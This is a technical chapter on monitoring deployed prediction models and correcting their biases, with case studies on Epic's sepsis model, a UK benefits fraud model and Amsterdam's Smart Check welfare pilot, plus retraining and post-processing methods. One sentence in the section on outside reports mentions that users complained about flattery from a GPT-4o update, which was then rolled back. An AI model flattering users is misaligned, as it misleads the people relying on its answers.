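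A lender can use predictions to fill in the missing outcomes for rejected applicants, but this distorts the comparison between groups if the lender rejects one group more often. Suppose equal shares of all male and female applicants would repay, and the predictions understate repayment among rejected applicants by 10 percentage points for both sexes. If the lender rejects 20% of men and 60% of women, the estimated repayment rate falls by 2 points for men and 6 for women, which creates a false gap of 4 points.

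A useful hospital model can appear to perform poorly because staff act on its alerts. Suppose a model raises 100 alerts, and 50 of those patients would have become seriously ill without treatment. Treatment prevents 30 of those cases, so the records show only 20 correct alerts, and the model's precision appears to be 20% instead of 50%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which a 16-point increase in the chance of treatment distorted measured precision by about 65% of its true value. A hospital that relied on such figures might switch off a model that was saving lives.

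Ansari and colleagues correct for this by estimating how many bad outcomes treatment prevented and adding them back. In their simulations, the corrected figures closely matched the true ones, but the method needs a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would remove the need for that estimate, but it might harm those patients.

### Random samples in a benefits system

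Random checks are easier to justify when the check does little harm. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Staff review the requests that the model flags, mixed with a randomly chosen control group. They aren't told the risk score or that a model made the referral, so they can't simply agree with the model. The random cases show how much fraud an untargeted search would find. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model was about three times as effective as random selection. For legitimate applicants whom it flagged, the median delay was one day.

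The department's fairness check was weaker than this set-up allowed. It compared how often the model flagged each group and how often those flags were correct, but did not use the random cases to check whether the model missed fraud more often in some groups than in others. Age was the only protected trait it could test, because too few flagged claimants had answered the questions on ethnicity, disability and other protected traits.

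The model flagged people in some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, but those flags were less often correct. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than British nationals, though staff rejected the same share of flagged requests from both groups. The age result is more worrying because a larger share of the people flagged in those age groups had done nothing wrong. The department decided to retrain the model and keep using it in the meantime.

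### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose software more than half of US hospitals and health systems used, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. (The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5.)

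*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, so it missed 67% of them, and 88% of its alerts were wrong. In only 183 of the cases it caught, the patient had not received antibiotics in time. The university's hospital had switched off the model's alerts early in the pandemic.

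The figures differed because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and dated onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians spotted, at the time they spotted them. Clinicians sometimes miss sepsis, as Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, pointed out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researchers used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after doctors had acted. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

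This is another failure caused by a proxy label, and ordinary monitoring would have missed it. A hospital that checked the model against billing codes every month could have seen figures close to Epic's and concluded that the model was working well.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is a different type of model, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in live use at four US health systems, across 227,091 hospital visits. For comparison, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

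| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A check by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no group for which the new version did notably worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest.

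A hospital has to run its own test because another hospital's threshold may not suit its patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, almost a third of Michigan's cases, because Epic advises against relying on scores from that period if no blood count is available. False alarms remain common, and staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study did not measure whether the model saves lives.

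The first version stayed in use after a better one was released. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Reports from outside

Monitoring detects changes only in what someone chose to measure. Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, as when users objected to the flattery that led OpenAI to roll back its GPT-4o update. But people complain only if they know something went wrong. A driver fined for someone else's car will notice, but a job applicant rejected by a model usually won't know that a model was involved, let alone that it rejects people like them more often.

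Complaints also help only if someone collects them. In a 2025 global survey of business leaders by the British standards body BSI, a third of organisations had a process for logging concerns or inaccuracies with AI, and 29% had one for managing AI incidents promptly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*.

An appeal is more informative than a complaint because someone re-examines the case and may correct the label. Appeals mostly reveal errors in unfavourable decisions, since people rarely appeal against a loan they should not have received or a scan that wrongly gave them the all-clear. The number of errors found also depends on who appeals. If a system wrongly rejects 50 people in each of two groups, and 20 from one group and 5 from the other appeal successfully, the first group will seem to have had four times as many wrongful rejections.

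Some appeals cannot change the model. A Californian prisoner who wants to challenge an automated risk score has to apply to the county that supplied the criminal record, because the prison department cannot change the score. The county may correct a wrong conviction date, but not a formula that overstates the risk for a whole group. In Britain, people can appeal against a refused Universal Credit advance in the usual way, but the Department for Work and Pensions' public record of the system, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists no separate appeal process for the model. Unless the department links successful appeals to the model's referrals, it cannot learn from them where the model goes wrong.

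Incident databases gather reports from many organisations, often from the news. They can show a buyer that a product has already failed elsewhere, and they can reveal patterns in separate mistakes, such as the wrongful arrests that followed face searches. They can't give an error rate, because nobody records how many searches went well, and they miss failures that never become news. Collecting from the news can also bring in stories that involve no failure, such as *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor about an opinion poll. Reporting systems for medical devices have similar weaknesses. *Methodologies for generating and evaluating clinical and performance evidence* (2026), a research review, lists underreporting, incomplete information and late signals, and concludes that such reports are mainly useful for spotting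 trends and suggesting hypotheses.

A *bias bounty* pays outsiders to find failures, much as software companies pay for reports of security holes. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in its photo-cropping program. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered artificial faces and showed that the program favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and to favour Latin script over Arabic. A bounty brings in people who know about failures that the developers never considered. In some research designs, an algorithm also merges valid submissions into the model. Bounties work only for systems that outsiders can test, which excludes, for example, a welfare model whose inputs are secret. A winning entry also doesn't establish how many users the failure affects.

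### Telling people about a known failure

A developer that knows about a failure should at least tell the people who rely on the model. The usual document for this is a *model card*, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. It describes what the model is for, what data its developers tested it on, and how well it performed for each group. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, goes further in its guidance and asks developers to record which sources of bias they found, what they did about them, and how well those measures worked.

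A card can also commit its owner to act. An example in *SMART* (2026), a card format for clinical AI, requires quarterly checks of calibration and of each subgroup's AUC. The owner must revalidate the model if the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10% or if the AUC falls below 0.72. Setting these limits in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away.

Disclosure is useful only if the measurements behind it are honest and relevant. Epic's information sheet for its first sepsis model gave an AUC, but hospitals could not have known from it how badly the model would perform on a clinical definition of sepsis. Model cards are also voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

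### Legal duties to correct

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the systems are in use. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, the organisations that use the system. If those organisations have reason to believe that a system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

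The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by a hiring tool could count even if nobody is physically hurt. But the Act sets no maximum gap between groups' error rates. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a provider could argue that a known gap is not a breach and needs no correction.

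These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which also widened the exception for bias testing, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems that private companies are already using before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

Many organisations would struggle to comply today. When ISACA, an international association for IT audit and security professionals, asked its European contacts in 2026 how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 59% did not know. Only 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

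In the US, a manufacturer that significantly changes an approved medical device normally needs fresh clearance, which discourages it from fixing a model that works but has a known weakness. Since 2022 the law has let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they carry. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

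Suppose a company's skin-cancer model performs poorly on dark skin because the company had few images of it. Under its plan, the company could retrain the model once it has 5,000 more of these images, and release the new version only if it misses fewer cancers on dark skin than the current one and no more on light skin. The plan would allow this update but not require it. It also covers only changes the company foresaw, so correcting an unexpected failure may still require a new application.

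## Retraining on better data or a different objective

Once a team has confirmed on fresh cases that a model fails on a particular slice, it can retrain the model. The team can change the training examples or the objective, which is the quantity that training is meant to minimize (usually the average loss).

### More examples and better labels

The simplest repair is to collect more examples from the group on which the model performs poorly, and a small experiment can suggest whether this will work. Suppose a model has 1,000 training examples from group B and gets 20% of the group wrong. The team retrains it with only 500 of those examples, then with 250. If the error rates are 24% and 28%, each doubling of the data has cut the error by four points, so reaching 12% would take about 4,000 examples, and probably more because returns tend to diminish. If the error rate stays near 20% in all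 three runs, the errors have another cause and more of the same data will not help.

New examples can also introduce a new shortcut. If a hospital adds X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest drains, but they all come from one clinic that supplies no healthy X-rays, the model may learn to recognise the clinic rather than the collapsed lung.

To find out whether the labels are wrong, a team can have two people relabel a random sample from each group without seeing the model's answer. Rechecking only the cases where the model disagrees with the label will find many errors, but it will miss wrong labels that the model has learned to reproduce, such as the scores of prejudiced assessors. If the label measures the wrong thing, as spending did when it was used to measure illness, the developer needs a different label.

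### Balancing groups, and the Waterbirds test

Researchers usually compare retraining methods on Waterbirds, the test with land and water birds that they also use for slice discovery. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird 95% of the time:

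| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A model that classified these bird images by background alone would be 95% accurate overall but wrong on every image in the two small groups. Ordinary training produces a milder version of this problem. In Sagawa and colleagues' first experiment, a model trained the ordinary way reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images but only 60.0% on the worst group.

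A developer who knows each image's group can balance the groups by discarding images until every group is the size of the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. Alternatively, the developer can keep every image and weight each one by the inverse of its group's share, so that the four groups count equally. One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

Reweighting has no effect on a model that has memorised its training data, because its loss on every example is close to zero and stays close to zero when multiplied by 62. Large neural networks easily memorise 56 images of waterbirds on land without learning anything that helps them classify new ones. Reweighting therefore needs regularisation, which is any technique that stops the model fitting its training data perfectly. Two common techniques are a penalty on large parameter values and early stopping, which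 ends training before the model has memorised the examples.

With these in place, Sagawa and colleagues used reweighting to raise worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%. Reweighting did not help on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the model decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut there is that words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with reweighting, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training. The weights depended only on the size of each group, but some groups are harder to learn than others of the same size.

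### Minimising the largest group loss

Sagawa and colleagues' own method, *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), adjusts the weights during training according to how badly each group is doing. Ordinary training looks for the model settings θ that minimise the average loss over all examples. Group DRO looks for the settings that minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

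minimise over θ: max over groups *g* of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the n_g examples in group *g*

Always training on the single worst group makes the process unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. The algorithm instead keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from some group *g* and calculate the model's loss ℓ on it.
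2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q × ℓ), where η_q is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to q_g: θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η_q is 0.5 (far larger than in practice). After one update for each group, the weights are 0.40 and 0.60. If the losses didn't change, five rounds would bring the weights to 0.12 and 0.88. In actual training, the second group's loss falls as its weight rises, so its weight then grows more slowly.

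Group DRO also needs regularisation. With standard settings, its worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where the model has to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs and blond men are rare. Ordinary training also scored 41.1% on CelebA. Early stopping raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

A further adjustment adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. Small groups have a bigger gap between training and test performance, and the extra term gives them more weight in training. In the Waterbirds dataset, the term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. In a model with a strong penalty on large parameter values, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to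 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Just Train Twice

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which is expensive when someone has to read thousands of comments and note which religions or races each one mentions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a model's mistakes instead. The method trains a first model briefly, lists the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model on data in which each listed example appears many times.

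The first model has to perform poorly, because a model trained for too long memorises the training data and leaves the list of errors empty. If training stops at the right moment, the model has learned the easy shortcut and fails where the shortcut misleads. On Waterbirds, the first model's errors included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training data.

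More than half of the listed images were waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. Waterbirds are only 23% of the training images, so the first model tends to answer "landbird". Removing the waterbirds on water from the list cut worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every listed image with a random one from the same group barely changed it (86.0%). The method therefore seems to work by rebalancing the groups rather than by finding especially instructive images.

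Mislabelled examples cause trouble here because a correct prediction from the first model counts as an error, which puts the example on the list. If 20 of the examples on the list come from a neglected group and 30 have incorrect labels, the second model trains repeatedly on those incorrect labels too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) is one attempt to handle shortcuts and bad labels together.

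### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network processes an image in layers, and the last layer combines the features that the earlier ones extract into an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether a model that relies on the background has failed to learn the features of birds, or has learned them but gives them too little weight. When they tested a model on the same birds against a plain grey background, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even a model trained without any birds on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94%.

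The developer can therefore repair the model by training it in the ordinary way, then replacing the last layer with one fitted on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer ten times with different random selections and averaged the results. Fitting it takes minutes on a single graphics processor because the rest of the network stays fixed.

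Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. In one artificial test, each image had a simple handwritten digit on top and a harder photograph of a car or truck below, and the digit predicted the answer perfectly in training. Retraining the last layer then recovered much less about the vehicle than when the digit was only 99% reliable. The method also had limited success in reducing image classifiers' well-known tendency to go by texture instead of shape. When the two conflicted, the original model went by shape 21% of the time. A new last layer trained on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81%.

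### How the methods compare

These results date from 2019 to 2022 and come from a network that was already ordinary then. Most are from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, but the reweighting figures are from Sagawa and colleagues. The averages apply if groups are as common in use as they were in training.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
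|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Discarding to balance | All training data | not given | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% |
| Reweighting | All training data | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | All training data | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation data, for tuning | 93.3% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data, for tuning and training | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

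All five repairs greatly improve accuracy on the worst group but lower the average, and throwing away 95% of the training images works nearly as well as the more elaborate methods. On 10,000 photographs with the same mix as the training data, ordinary training would make about 190 mistakes and last-layer retraining about 580, so a birdwatching app might reasonably prefer the original model. Since accuracy rose on the small groups, it must have fallen on the large ones, and that fall closed part of the gap.

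Differences of a few points between the methods mean little, because the same method's score varies from paper to paper. Sagawa and colleagues reported that group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes generating extra training images, reports 89.9% for group DRO, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 82.2%. Ordinary training has scored from 60% to 75%, depending on how the researchers tuned it.

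Methods that seem not to need group labels still need them for tuning. Developers choose a method's settings, such as when to stop training, by trying several on a *validation set*, a separate batch of labelled cases. Liu and colleagues picked the settings with the best worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels for the validation set. When they picked the settings with the best average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. It was then no better than ordinary training. The validation set can be small, though. The method still scored 86.9% with 119 images, but dropped to 76.0% with half as many.

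Group DRO can lose its advantage over ordinary training when only some of the training data has group labels. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), it reached 83% accuracy on the minority groups in Waterbirds with complete labels, but with partial labels it did no better than ordinary training, which reached 60%. Group DRO also can't make up for missing examples. In *Automated Background Swapping*, its worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the two small groups were removed from the training data. A developer whose data lacks such groups has to collect or create the missing examples.

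### Newer methods that need no group labels

Researchers still sort methods by how much they rely on group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), for example, separates methods that need labels for training, those that need them only for validation, and those that need none. The last kind suits the many organisations that have no group labels.

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, combine slice discovery with a language model that writes extra training examples. Their system trains a text classifier for a while and then repeats a cycle:

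1. It clusters the training texts by meaning and by the answers the classifier gives, so that each slice contains similar texts that the classifier treats alike.
2. It compares the mix of labels in each slice with the mix in the whole dataset. If 20% of all disaster tweets are requests for help but only 5% of those in one slice are, requests are in deficit there.
3. It picks the examples of the missing label on which the classifier does worst, and asks the language model to rewrite them with a different structure and different names, keeping the meaning that determines the label.
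4. It discards rewrites that the classifier treats very differently from the original or that are too similar to it, adds the rest to the training data, and trains again.

Rao and colleagues used group labels only to score the results. On five collections of text, including disaster tweets, business reviews and hateful posts, their system's worst-group performance was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than the best rival method's. The smallest gain, on the disaster tweets, amounts to about two tweets in a group of 600. With a different underlying classifier, the system did worse than Just Train Twice on the disaster tweets (69.5% against 70.2%) and tied with the best rival on the reviews and the hateful posts. The system is useful for a team without group labels, but it does not make the older methods obsolete.

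The same swap hurt Diverse Prototypical Ensembles, a 2025 method that trains several classifiers on top of a network's fixed features, much more. Its worst-group accuracy on hateful posts fell from 56.7% to 34.3%. Last-layer retraining also depends on fixed features, so a team should test it on its own model before relying on the Waterbirds result.

Aiming for the same mix of labels everywhere is also risky. If requests for help really are rarer in one kind of disaster, adding invented requests teaches the classifier a false base rate, and it may then detect requests where there are none. The language model can also introduce wrong labels and stereotypes, which Rao and colleagues' filters reduce but cannot rule out.

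### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has a single shortcut, which the researchers added deliberately. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built a set of car photographs with two shortcuts. The model has to tell city cars from country cars, and in the training photographs both the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, usually match the type of car. Methods that used labels for only one shortcut reduced the model's reliance on that shortcut but increased its reliance on the other.

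Suppose the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Balancing the data by background makes the background useless as a clue, but the object still matches 95% of the time, so the model is likely to rely on it more. Balancing by both requires enough photographs in which neither matches the car, and only one in 400 is like that.

Li and colleagues also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet. Many of its photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and nearly every modern vision model they tested did worse when they added a similar watermark to other pictures. Their remedy trains a separate last layer for each type of shortcut and combines the results. It handled several shortcuts at once, but developers have to know what the shortcuts are to use it.

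### A repair that holds at one hospital

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested whether fixes for bias still work on new patients. They trained models to detect disease in chest X-rays from six collections around the world, and in images of skin and eyes. The models picked up patients' race, sex and age from the images and used them as shortcuts. Retraining methods, including balanced sampling and group DRO, closed much of the gap between groups on new patients from the same source while keeping the models accurate.

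The models that were fairest at the original hospital were often not the fairest elsewhere. A repair is fitted to the patients, machines and diagnoses in its training data, which differ between hospitals. The models that stayed fairest at new hospitals tended to be those whose internal features contained the least information about patients' demographics. A developer can measure this before release without data from the buyer's hospital, so it is a sensible way to choose between models that look equally fair.

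### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam used a reweighted model on real welfare applications and published enough for outsiders to see what happened. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year, the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who received childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

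When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, so that there would be fewer investigations and a higher share of them would find errors. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

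Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city supplied the code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data, because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, but the results largely agreed with its internal reports.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It learned from about 3,400 past investigations, which made it vulnerable in two ways. The labels were investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. Also, more than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

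In 2022 the city tested the model on earlier applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse's figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much the size of the problem depended on the measure:

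| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not warrant investigation (the false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off on that measure and 70% worse off on the false positive rate. If the city had brought both groups to 15% on the measure it chose, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still have had a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a blameless Dutch applicant.

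To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data by nationality and label. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to Western applicants and less to non-Western ones, and among the rest it did the reverse. In the usual form of this technique, a case's weight is the number of cases with its nationality and label that there would be if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. For example, if 270 of 600 Western cases and 260 of 400 non-Western cases deserved investigation, the overall rate would be 53%. The 270 Western cases would then each get a weight of 318/270, or 1.18, and the 260 non-Western ones 212/260, or 0.82. In the weighted data, both groups have a rate of 53%, so facts that merely hint at nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

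On the test data this worked. By the city's measure, Western and non-Western applicants were now about equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong had grown. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the new model put this group, which the city had not checked, at a greater disadvantage.

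The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had already asked the city to stop. It wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, and that checking everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with "valuable input". The city dropped age and some other variables at the council's suggestion but continued the project.

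The live pilot ran for about three months in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, an employee checked each flagged application before a full investigation began, and another made the final decision.

The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than a caseworker's.

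Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, as one would expect from a model trained on data in which more than half of the cases deserved investigation. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 7 percentage points. The pilot was too small to establish or rule out such a gap.

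Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took roughly that position. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that he said the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating, and that he wanted about another 12 months to refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify continuing with a model that showed so much bias. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

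Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as migrant women. His main objection was that it is wrong to judge people by data on how others behaved. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the money might have been better spent on staff who talk to people in need.

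Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, was uneasy for a different reason. While testing Smart Check, the city had also tested its caseworkers for bias and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups the model wrongly flagged in the pilot. The city went back to relying on caseworkers when it stopped the pilot, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases.

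## Correcting a model's outputs without retraining it

Amsterdam could retrain Smart Check because the city had the code and the training data. A customer that has only a vendor's scores can't retrain the model, but it can use *post-processing*, which means adjusting a model's scores or decisions after the model has computed them. To set this up, an organisation needs the scores from past cases, the outcomes of those cases, and a record of which group each person belonged to.

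Correcting a model's outputs doesn't require the vendor's cooperation. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) took scores from a standard model, trained on Pennsylvania census data without regard to fairness, and adjusted the resulting decisions until they roughly met the paper's fairness constraints for overlapping groups defined by sex and race. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) compared this kind of adjustment, called post-processing, with methods that change the training. Changing the training could give higher accuracy, but post-processing usually got closer to equal treatment of groups.

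Post-processing can't fix a wrong label, because it adjusts scores to match the outcome the organisation recorded. Adjusting the care-management algorithm's scores to match each race's spending would still have left Black patients sicker than White patients with the same score.

### Recalibrating scores for each group

In the earlier example, the model's score of 70% was right on average, but 80 in 100 men and 60 in 100 women with that score were ill. The simplest repair is to replace 70% with 80% for men and 60% for women, and to correct every other score in the same way. Few organisations have enough cases to correct each score separately, so they usually fit a curve from old scores to new ones. *Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and *isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases.

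Neither method reverses the order in which the model ranks people within a group. If the model can't distinguish ill women from healthy ones, recalibration will give every woman roughly the same score. The new scores will be better calibrated than the original ones, but no more useful for deciding whom to treat.

Recalibrating scores by group and then applying one threshold has the same effect as applying a different threshold to each group's original scores. In the example, a woman would need a higher original score than a man to reach the same corrected risk.

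### Separate thresholds and equalised odds

A deployer can also choose each group's threshold to equalise an error rate across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two such targets in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For loans, *equal opportunity* means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. *Equalised odds* also requires that people who would default have the same chance of approval in every group.

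"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" calculates what each target would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 that cover four racial groups. It assumes the lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers at a given score keep up with all their debts.

| Rule | Share of the maximum possible profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
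| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Same approval rate for every group | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. Equal opportunity removes that gap but reduces profit by about 7%. The exact figure is only illustrative, because Hardt and colleagues counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

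Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group. Equalised odds usually needs an element of chance, because the scores are often more accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose the best threshold for group B approves 75% of the people who would repay and 30% of those who would default. Group A's scores are more accurate:

| Threshold for group A | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would default |
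|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 50% |
| 650 | 85% | 25% |
| 700 | 55% | 10% |

No single threshold gives group A the same 75% and 30% as group B. The lender can reach those figures by approving everyone in group A who scores above 700, rejecting everyone below 600, and tossing a coin for each person in between. This has the same effect as randomly applying the 600 threshold to half of the applicants and the 700 threshold to the rest, and the results of the two thresholds average to 75% and 30%.

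*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) criticises how this randomisation treats individuals. Applicants with scores of 601 and 699 have the same 50% chance of approval, although the second is a much better risk. An applicant with a score of 701 is certain to be approved. Two identical applicants can also get opposite decisions, which a lender would struggle to justify to the one it rejected.

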